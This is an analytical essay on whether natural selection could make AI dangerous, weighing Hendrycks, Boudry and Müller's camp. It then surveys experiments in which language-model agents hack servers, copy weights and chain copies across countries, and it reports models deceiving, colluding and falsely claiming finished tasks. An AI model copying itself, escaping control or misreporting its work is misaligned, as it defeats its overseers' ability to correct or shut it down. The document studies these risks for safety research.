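Life offers one precedent on a planetary scale. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria released oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis, and over time this made much of the planet hostile to organisms that could not tolerate it. Müller and colleagues cite the case because it involved neither intelligence nor malice. But the organisms that suffered could not detect the cause or oppose it, and the change was extremely slow. People would have far more time than they needed to respond to anything that gradual, so the comparison is useful only if AI could spread much faster or conceal what it was doing.

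Robotics researchers had already argued that catastrophe might not require human-level intelligence. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, considered machines that select parents among themselves, mix or mutate their designs and build the offspring with 3D printers and robot arms. They concluded that animal-level intelligence could be enough for significant harm, because such robots would have bodies and could cooperate in large numbers, as ants and wasps do. They distinguished three dangers:

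- *Multiplication*: the robots become so numerous that they strip an area of space, energy or materials, like a plague of locusts.
- *Maladaptation*: selection for a task favors harmful ways of doing it, such as dismantling houses for the stone.
- *Domination*: the robots become superior to people and start to arrange life for them, perhaps with good intentions.

Only domination involves surpassing humans. An earlier paper, *Embodied artificial evolution*, had called uncontrolled population growth "runaway evolution" and recommended a kill switch.

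The argument applies only partly to software. A swarm of robots could do damage by eating crops or breaking things, while an AI agent has to work through computers, money and people, which takes more skill. But robots are easier to contain. Eiben and colleagues propose letting them reproduce only in a central facility that people could shut down, whereas copying an open-weight model requires no such facility.

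Szathmáry warns of more than plagues and shortages. He says AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" in a new *major transition*, his term for the rare events in which life reorganized itself at a deeper level, as when single cells joined to form bodies. He and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1995. But according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), they thought that each past transition could easily have failed to happen and that there might be no more. Müller and colleagues see early signs of another in AI's growing complexity and in teams of agents that work as one. Brooks replies that such things also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution and aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

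Even a real transition need not end with humans losing. Past transitions often joined separate organisms into a larger whole. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a proposal by Rainey and a colleague, Hochberg, that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. Evolutionary theory therefore allows for replacement, partnership or little change, but we can't yet use it to predict which to expect.

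*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* claims instead that replication is *necessary* for computers to succeed humans. They would have to copy themselves without any human help and keep getting better at it. This is plausible if succeeding humans means outlasting them, but less convincing if it means taking control, because a superintelligent system could have people build and run its copies, as AI companies already do for their models.

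### Hendrycks's earlier argument

Three years before the paper on evolvable AI, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* reached a similar warning by another route. Hendrycks's argument goes like this:

1. AI populations will meet the conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction.
2. Competition will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to the most effective agents will beat those that hold back.
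3. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, which spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.
5. AIs will also become more intelligent than people, who will then be unable to contain the selfish ones.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, because Hendrycks doesn't require AI systems to copy themselves. A company that reuses the data and methods behind its last model already provides the inheritance that evolution needs. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports the broader claim that selection doesn't require copying, with simulations in which it changes a population whose members never reproduce.

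Hendrycks supports the second premise with the history of AI. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The learning systems that replaced it are more capable and much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because most customers would think a disobedient product performs badly.

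Whether the third premise holds depends on circumstances. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only not to get caught. The second has more options, so he expects it to do better generally. Suppose that law-abiding agents spread by 10 percent a year and lawbreaking ones would spread by 20 percent without interference. If courts had one in five lawbreakers withdrawn each year, their numbers would shrink by 4 percent a year (1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96), and selection would favor obeying the law. If courts caught only one in twenty, the lawbreakers would grow by 14 percent a year, faster than the law-abiding agents.

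Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly in his sense, whatever its aims. This broad definition makes it more plausible that selfish AIs will be common, but it also means that their being selfish gives less reason to think they will be dangerous.

The fifth premise comes from the superiority view. Hendrycks makes the same comparison with gorillas as Bostrom. To show how large the gap might become, he assumes that AI could think a million times faster than people, so each second a person took to reply would be equivalent to 11 days for the AI. He argues that evolution would lead AIs to act against human interests, and that people could not stop them because the AIs would be more intelligent.

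Müller and colleagues argue that AI could be catastrophic without being more intelligent than people, because of its numbers, manipulation, rapid adaptation and the difficulty of wiping out anything that evolves. They can therefore place the threshold lower than Hendrycks does, but they depend more on analogies with microbes, because they have to explain how systems less able than people could overcome organized human resistance.

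Hendrycks thinks market competition already subjects AI to natural selection, whereas Müller and colleagues mainly fear a future in which AI systems copy themselves outside human control. If Hendrycks is right, AI is already evolving even though companies still decide which models to build and sell. Boudry objects that those companies breed AI for obedience, much as farmers breed cattle to be calm.

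## Does selection make AI dangerous while humans do the selecting?

When people choose which AI systems to copy, they mostly get what they select for, and so far they have mostly selected for obedience. This is the best reason to doubt Hendrycks's claim that competition between companies is already breeding selfish AI. But selection can also produce traits that nobody chose. In a simulated market that charged language-model agents for the amount of text they wrote, selection produced agents that got nine out of ten sums wrong. This was poor service rather than an attempt to gain power, but selection produced it without any agent intending it.

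### How Darwinian is the evolution of AI?

In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that this is not enough to predict what AI will be like. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places every evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how accurately members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are only marginally Darwinian, such as empires, which compete and grow without having offspring, and most computer viruses, whose offspring never vary.

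Boudry and Friederich argue that AI differs from the ideal case in at least three ways:

- *Variation.* Organisms vary mostly through small random changes. Engineers make large, planned ones, and may replace a whole design at once.
- *Inheritance.* An animal inherits its genes from its parents. AI developers borrow from rivals and from older products, so the lines of descent become tangled and selection has less to work on.
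- *Selection.* In the wild, nobody decides which variants should survive. In AI development, people with some foresight do, and the two philosophers consider this the most important difference.

Boudry and Friederich mention that bacteria also swap genes, yet bacteria still evolve very well, so the point about inheritance is weaker than it looks.

The point about selection is much stronger. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural selection and deliberate breeding because both satisfy the minimal conditions. Boudry and Friederich reply that this difference is decisive for predicting whether AI will be selfish. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or prevented them from mating. This was selection in the full technical sense, and it made dogs meeker.

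### What domestication does not guarantee

Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that people control reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. A weapon would fully qualify if an army improved it by keeping the deadliest version of each generation. A domesticated AI can therefore still be dangerous, depending on what its breeders want.

Competition between breeders doesn't necessarily favor dangerous traits either. Air travel became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 and exposed serious security failures, the legal settlements helped drive the airline into bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor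 and even its makers don't understand its inner workings. But for millennia, crop breeders didn't understand how their plants worked either. They had accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, but they were still selecting for what people wanted.

The comparison with airlines works best where customers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Customers hear about plane crashes, but an AI model that gave subtly bad advice, or had a fault that showed up only years later, might keep its customers.

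A more troubling possibility is that an AI system understands which traits people are selecting for and pretends to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. For a Darwinian explanation, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't show that human selection would remove selfish goals that arose some other way, such as by accident in training. Boudry and Friederich also say that they aren't ruling out other catastrophes from deceptive AI.

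Their reassurance holds only while humans control copying. Like Hendrycks, they fear that if superintelligent systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money, selection would favor those that resisted being switched off. They can't rule out that someone will set up such a competition on purpose, or that systems will escape control through human error. Even then, blind evolution would require the copies to vary, and very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead. People would then face the danger that the superiority view predicts.

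### Are many breeders still breeders?

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected in *Evolvable AI* that this picture of domestication is too reassuring. Boudry answered in May in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and in July in a letter to PNAS, to which the three scientists replied. The two sides agree that breeding differs from open evolution and that open evolution would be dangerous. They disagree about how well breeding protects people and how close AI is to escaping it.

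One objection is that nobody controls the breeding of open-weight models, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, call this "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select a model for docility, but a social media platform might then select its descendants for holding people's attention, and criminals might select them for skill at attacks.

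Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners produced new breeds without any central plan, often without knowing they were doing it. He thinks AI is less likely to converge on a single selfish type because its many breeders want different things. If a company breeds a chatbot to be addictive, he says, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

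He is right that these are human choices, but human choices can still do great harm. People choose to make and smoke cigarettes, which have killed a great many of them. His argument about variety also fails for any trait that helps a model get selected under many different criteria. For example, people might want chatbots for tutoring, friendship and business advice, and prefer the flattering version of each. To investigate whether such traits are spreading, researchers could compare popular modified models with the originals.

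Part of this dispute is only about words. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet to be sweeter. Boudry considers that kind of talk misleading, because human tastes already explain the sweetness, but both sides would predict the same outcome from the breeding.

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Farmers have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect how easy they are to control, such as fur color or the taste of milk, whereas AI companies select for intelligence. Müller and colleagues warn that this is "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry offers the chess computer as a counterexample, but it can't reason about its off switch, unlike the agents companies now develop.

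Boudry is right that selecting for intelligence is not the same as selecting for rebellion, because greater intelligence doesn't supply a motive to escape. But it does make mistakes in selection more serious. Unlike a bad-tempered cow, an intelligent AI with harmful tendencies might be able to hide them from its developers or get through a firewall.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues add that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their behavior rather than their inner workings, and so could miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders always judged dogs this way, knowing nothing about their genes. But a breeder who misjudged a dog found out when it bit someone, and a bite does limited harm. Suppose an AI agent fails disastrously in one task out of a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing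 a failure. If people then give the agent ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on how bad a single failure can be.

Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is pushing companies toward better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. These scores are evidence that selection is improving the traits the tests measure, but they don't resolve the worry about rare failures, which the tests are likely to miss.

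### Is deception evidence that breeding is failing?

Müller and colleagues say that AI models already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers for bad behavior can survive ordinary safety measures. If so, the people selecting AI systems may not be able to tell which ones are safe.

Boudry thinks it is premature to call this deception. Language models learn from human writing, so a model given a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write, just as a model given a romance writes declarations of love. In biology, he argues, deception helps the deceiver's genes spread. A moth whose wing pattern fools predators leaves more offspring, even though it doesn't know it is deceiving them. A language model gains no offspring by fooling a user, and companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, so deception makes a model less likely to be kept as it is.

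The three scientists reply that deception gives AI leverage over people, however the deception arose. An agent could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make varied copies of itself, which could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

Deceptive answers from today's models are not evidence that selection has favored deceptive models over honest ones for many generations, but Müller and colleagues' argument doesn't require such evidence. A false report misleads the person choosing between models, even if the model was only imitating a character in a novel. Retraining also removes only the deception that somebody notices. If developers caught clumsy lies and missed skillful ones, they could select for skill at lying while trying to select for honesty.

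Rana and Singh, in their own letter to PNAS, say this would become most serious if deceptive variants could persist, combine with one another and be selected across many deployments. A memory file that gave each new copy instructions for getting past the tests would meet that description, but an isolated lie in a test wouldn't.

### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeder?

Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which programming agents rewrite their own code, as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring. He is right by the definition both sides use. None of the agents could get into the archive by hiding from the researchers or winning over a user.

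Godfrey-Smith's space also shows what the scientists may have had in mind. In an ordinary breeding program, people choose which animals mate, and the variation comes from chance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people have handed the writing of variations over to AI but kept control of selection. If a company replaced the tests with the agents' earnings and let a program copy the agents automatically, it would hand over much of the selection too, and the breeding could end without anyone announcing it.

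Rana and Singh therefore want measurable thresholds in place of the two broad categories. They propose that developers keep lineage records listing the prompts, memories, tools and added weights that each version of an agent took from earlier ones. An auditor could use these records to check who or what decided that a version should spread. The records would be much harder to collect for open-weight models, whose users don't have to report what they change. Rana and Singh also propose limits, such as barring agents from deploying themselves without supervision.

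### The "Wuhan moment" and the case for precaution

In a passage on self-replicating AI, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

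Boudry doubts this too. He says that before 2020 many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to come from influenza, and that a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have lowered the risk without removing it. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which escaped AI systems would cause trouble. He offers this as a criticism, but it can also support precaution. If nobody can foresee which kinds of self-replicating agent would be dangerous, it makes sense to restrict all of them.

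Further research could settle much of the argument about many breeders, intelligence and deception, but not how much evidence people should demand before they act. Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They find it alarming that Hendrycks and a founder of the theory of major transitions have reached similar "intuitions" about the danger.

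Boudry questions the rule, noting that Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic over fears of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more of them. He also questions the choice of experts, because he thinks predicting what AI will "want" requires knowledge of psychology and biology as well as machine learning. Müller and Szathmáry are biologists, however, so this second objection doesn't count against them as it might against programmers.

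The two sides are closer in practice than their dispute suggests. Boudry takes seriously the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are both terrible and irreversible, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Such a ban would impose little burden, since few people have a legitimate use for an agent that copies itself without supervision. Rules on open-weight models or automated improvement would be much more burdensome, and there the two sides' standards of evidence could lead to different laws.

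### Drift is not yet selection

Experiments on "self-evolving" agents have produced some alarming results, but most of them don't test the Darwinian claim, because an agent whose behavior changes with experience is learning. A dog that learns to steal food hasn't evolved. Selection makes such dogs more common only if they leave more puppies than dogs that don't steal.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied several kinds of learning in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one experiment, a programming agent running on Alibaba's model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for itself, while the model's weights stayed the same. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With access to its notes, it refused only 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the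 agent to treat its notes as references and not as rules raised refusals to 66.9 percent.

The agent's notes were a form of inheritance from one task to the next, and they varied with experience. But there was only one agent and it had no offspring, so there was no selection between rivals, and the harmful tendency that grew in it didn't spread to others.

Another of their experiments came closer to breeding. Over 20 rounds, a program called AFlow tried different ways of organizing an agent's work, building on earlier versions and favoring those that scored well on programming tests. The best version refused 5.6 percent of requests for harmful code, compared with 36.3 percent for the original arrangement. It produced three answers and picked one, and it tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. People set the test and a program chose the versions,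 and safety got worse because the test didn't measure it. This supports the worry that breeding can go wrong, although AFlow was searching for one good design rather than maintaining a population of agents.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied learning by one agent and then imitation within a group. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. After the model had seen five easy problems that it could solve without the tool, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57 to 17 percent, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 percent. The record of earlier problems and rewards carried over to the hard problems. Neglecting a useful tool is poor judgment, and is a failure of alignment only in a loose sense.

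In the group experiment, eight agents running on Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's money grew by 20 percent. If too few did, the colluders lost 20 percent, and agents who stayed out kept what they had. Colluding made money on average only if it was more likely than not to succeed. Every agent could see the others' past choices and their results.

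Collusion spread from round to round when it needed only two or four colluders to succeed, even among agents that the researchers had trained to avoid it, but declined and often almost vanished when it needed six or eight. Training helped at first. When four colluders were needed, the better of two training methods cut the initial rate of collusion from 77 percent to 36 percent.

Harmful behavior did spread here, but by imitation. The same eight agents took part throughout, and none died or reproduced. The agents saw the payoffs and reasoned about them, so although their strategies could be described as evolving, as customs do in human societies, this wasn't the blind process that is supposed to produce selfishness without anyone intending it.

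Selection could still act on what an agent learns, since the agent might pass its notes, including any bad habits, to its copies. Whether such a habit became common would depend on whether agents with it left more copies.

### Selection for cheap answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

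In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it wrote. It broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but a typical agent at the start used about 309 and went bankrupt after five rounds.

The researchers removed bankrupt agents. To replace each one, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". Claude didn't know which market the prompt was for. The agents had no memory and never learned the rules or their results, so they couldn't scheme. As a control, the researchers ran populations in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

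| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The charge per token selected for short answers, which made the agents' arithmetic much worse because the model does sums better when it writes out the steps. Evolved prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

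The control matters because rewriting a prompt might change it in some direction even without selection. The rise in accuracy under random copying was not statistically significant, but if the rise was real, rewriting tends to improve accuracy. Selection for brevity would then have lowered accuracy despite that tendency, and some of the improvement in the market with fines may have come from the rewriting.

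So a harmful trait did spread through a population by selection, without anyone aiming for it. This was still breeding in Boudry's sense, because the researchers wrote the payment rules and did all the copying. The result supports the scientists' claim that breeding can go wrong, but it doesn't show selection for selfishness in any alarming sense. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that cheap, bad advice could do better in fields where nobody checks the answers.

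### When language models have offspring

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), models train their own offspring. Each model writes out a "genome", a short program that trains a new model to write the same program. If the new model makes a mistake in writing it, its own offspring may inherit the mistake as a mutation. These models can do little except reproduce. The largest had about 1.2 million parameters, while large language models have billions.

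Hintze gave a population of 100 such models equal computing budgets. Each model had to use its budget for its own training first and could use the rest to produce offspring. Nobody scored the models or chose which ones reproduced. The original model made an exact copy of itself only about 5.5 percent of the time. After 16 generations, the survivors did so 92 percent of the time, largely because of two mutations that improved their training. This was closer to open selection than the simulated market was, although Hintze wrote the rules and kept the models in a sealed environment. The trait that spread was accurate copying, which harmed nobody.

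In an earlier version, Hintze selected parents for how quickly they replicated rather than for whether their offspring worked. One mutant replicated extremely quickly because it barely trained its offspring, and by the seventeenth generation it held 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

Traits that didn't affect success decayed. Hintze followed one line of models that carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, while selection favored only fast and accurate copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model could answer only 84 of the questions.

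A commenter on Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are likelier to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Obedient AI that escaped might likewise stay fairly docile for a while. But Hintze's result suggests that once obedience no longer helped a system get copied, it could wear away, even if nothing selected against obedience.

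Evolution could also stop by itself. In another set of experiments, the models copied their weights directly and added random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The populations got only slightly better at a simple game of catching falling blocks, and most of those with the highest mutation rate died out. In twelve populations, a small change instead disabled the models' own mutation instruction, so they made perfect copies from then on and could no longer adapt.

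Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on the path to Darwinian evolution. Making exact copies of a model's weights produces no variation. Training a new model on the parent's output does produce variation, but it is slow and loses knowledge. When Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, the new model took about two days to train on a data-center chip and recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests.

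That conclusion is too comforting, because agents can pass on more than their weights. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents all had identical weights, and they evolved within 25 rounds through their prompts alone. A capable model that copied its weights perfectly but gave each copy slightly different instructions would create plenty of variation for selection to act on, with almost no extra effort.

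## Can current AI systems copy themselves?

Escaped agents could evolve only if they could make working copies of themselves without help. In experiments, several models can now do this. The best open-weight model in a May 2026 study broke into a server and set up a working copy of itself there in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse. But the researchers had told it to do so and had made the server easy to break into. None of the main studies has found a model copying itself, unasked, onto properly defended computers.

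### The parts of self-replication

The first tests covered only parts of the copying process. In July 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation and tested agents on 12 practical tasks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists three of these tasks as involving copying: setting up an open-source model on a rented server, building a new agent, and making an agent restart whenever its machine did. The agents could run commands and recover from some mistakes, but they got stuck in loops, made unrealistic plans and had a poor understanding of how they themselves worked.

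The most detailed breakdown comes from *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues (April 2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They divide replication into four parts:

- *Obtaining weights*: getting a copy of the model's own weights out of the computers that hold them.
- *Obtaining resources*: getting the money or computing power to run more copies.
- *Replicating onto new computers*: installing a copy there and starting it.
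- *Persistence*: keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

The test has 20 families of tasks, each belonging to one of these parts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

That standard is lower than it sounds. A model that succeeds in only 7 percent of attempts would pass, because it has a 52 percent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>). A 7 percent success rate might be enough for an agent that can fail undetected and try again, but not for one whose first failed theft sets off an alarm.

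AISI's *RepliBench* announcement reports that models could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent suitable machines and handle cryptocurrency, and that they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They could not pass the kind of identity check that banks use, and they had trouble getting model weights past realistic security and building agents that would keep running for a long time. Some of the failures may not show a lack of ability, because models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, skipped steps that seemed unethical, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on.

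AISI concludes that a model that fails at some of the component tasks probably can't replicate, and that a model that succeeds at all of them might still fail to combine them. The first conclusion assumes that a model needs to do every task, but some models don't. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so nobody has to steal them. An agent that can break into other people's computers doesn't have to rent any, so it avoids the identity check. An open-weight model that is good at hacking can therefore skip two of the hardest obstacles in the test.

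### Copying to a computer that the researchers provide

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process at once. They announced in 2024 that AI had passed the "self-replicating red line", and in 2025 they tested 32 models, giving each ten attempts. They used only models they could run on their own machines. An agent that depends on a closed model can copy its own software, but the copy stops working if the company switches off the model.

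The researchers told each agent to copy itself to a second virtual computer and gave it the login details. They didn't explain how, and they left out some of the necessary software so the agent would have to notice what was missing and install it. An attempt counted as a success if the copy ran independently of the original and answered a greeting. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones had two hours.

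Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The two best, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven of ten attempts. One of the successful models had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good personal computer. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeded seven times could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 percent, and a model with a true rate of 10 percent would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. Some of the other 21 models may therefore have been able to copy themselves too.

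General capability helped. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.69, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. That correlation accounts for a little under half of the variation in success, so other factors also mattered. Qwen2.5-32B did as well as Mistral Large, which is almost four times its size.

None of these models was among the best of its time, and all were far below humans in general capability. This supports one claim of the evolvability view, that an AI system can replicate without being superior to humans. But the researchers had made the task easier by supplying the login. The models then had to copy files, install software and start a program, which system administrators do every day.

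### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, made the agents get access for themselves. They gave each agent the address of a server with a security flaw and told it to break in and set up a working model there, along with the software that makes the model an agent. The agent had to find the flaw on its own. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The project took more than 1,000 runs.

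The table shows the results for the first server. Some models refused the task in many runs, so the table gives two success rates, one that excludes those runs and one that counts them as failures.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
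| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

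The rise in success rate from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months and is much too large to be due to chance. Even allowing for the small number of runs, the true success rate is probably below 18 percent for the older model and above 65 percent for the newer one. Among the open-weight models, a newer generation mattered more than size. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many parameters, although the two used different agent software.

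Almost all of this progress was in moving the weights and getting the copy running, rather than in hacking. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, and GPT-5 did so in 45 of 47, but they failed at the steps that followed. Opus 4.6 was about as good at breaking in as Opus 4 but far better at those later steps.

Setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine is ordinary software work, so a developer who trains an AI to program better will probably also make it better at copying itself, whether or not anyone intends that. The ability to replicate is a different threshold from general superiority, but the same training seems to bring AI closer to both.

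### What the closed models copied

Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers, so in the Palisade experiment they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Opus 4.6 therefore didn't replicate itself in the strict sense. It copied a weaker model, which succeeded 19 percent of the time in its own runs, compared with 81 percent for Opus 4.6.

The figure for Opus 4.6 still suggests what open-weight models may be able to do once they catch up. It also shows that a closed model could spread a working agent without stealing anything from its developer, as long as that agent ran on someone else's model. Whether it would count as the same agent is partly a matter of definition, but a person trying to shut it down would have much the same problem either way.

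The open-weight models copied their own weights, and Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started new agents from saved copies of Qwen3.5-122B and had them attack servers with different flaws. Excluding refusals, 19 percent of attempts succeeded at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If each agent got only one try, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand times (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). An agent that could keep trying would do much better, so this figure measures the reliability of single attempts rather than how far the copies could spread.

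In one demonstration, researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt and then left it alone. It broke into a server in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy broke into a server in Finland and set up another, which did the same in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued. They had arranged the route in advance, and each copy's prompt included the next server's address. Because this was a single successful chain, we can't infer from it how often such chains would succeed.

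The copies had the same weights and prompts, but the agents chose different ways of installing and starting them, so their setups varied. For the evolvability view, this variation would matter if later copies inherited it and if it affected how many copies they made, but the study didn't measure either.

### How hard is a real target?

Each server in the Palisade study had one simple flaw and no other defenses, such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Once inside the application, the agent could easily find what it needed to take over the whole machine, which is rarely true of real servers. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the results to look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

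This criticism is right about the study, but it may not hold for long. AI agents have since broken into real organizations, including Hugging Face in July 2026, and the best models can find serious flaws in widely used software. It is therefore less reassuring than it was in May that the study's break-in was easy. The study does not show whether an agent could get into a defended network and then go unnoticed during the long work of setting up a copy.

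Model size is another obstacle. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving so much data across a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because it needs so much computing power. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine in places that run AI. An agent would have to target those places anyway, since few other computers have the chips to run such a model.

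Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding a server with a suitable chip. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single data-center chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, but only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have anything suitable. Outside a test, an agent would have to find one that it could both reach and break into. The researchers didn't test this search, because they told the agents where to go.

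Which step looks hardest also depends on how much help the agents get. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a similar experiment in his newsletter. The agent found about 80 percent of the flaws, exploited about 53 percent of those it found, and copied itself in 88 percent of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 37 percent. Copying was the easiest step because the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for it, whereas it was the hardest in the Palisade study, where agents had to work out the setup themselves. Once somebody publishes such tools, a model might no longer need the engineering skill that separated Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.

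### Tests of later models

Models have improved since the Palisade study. In October 2026 Anthropic published its own experiments testing whether models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading without human help. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. GLM-5.2 is from the same open-weight family as the model that built attacks on Firefox. The tests were simplified, with some of the security steps removed.

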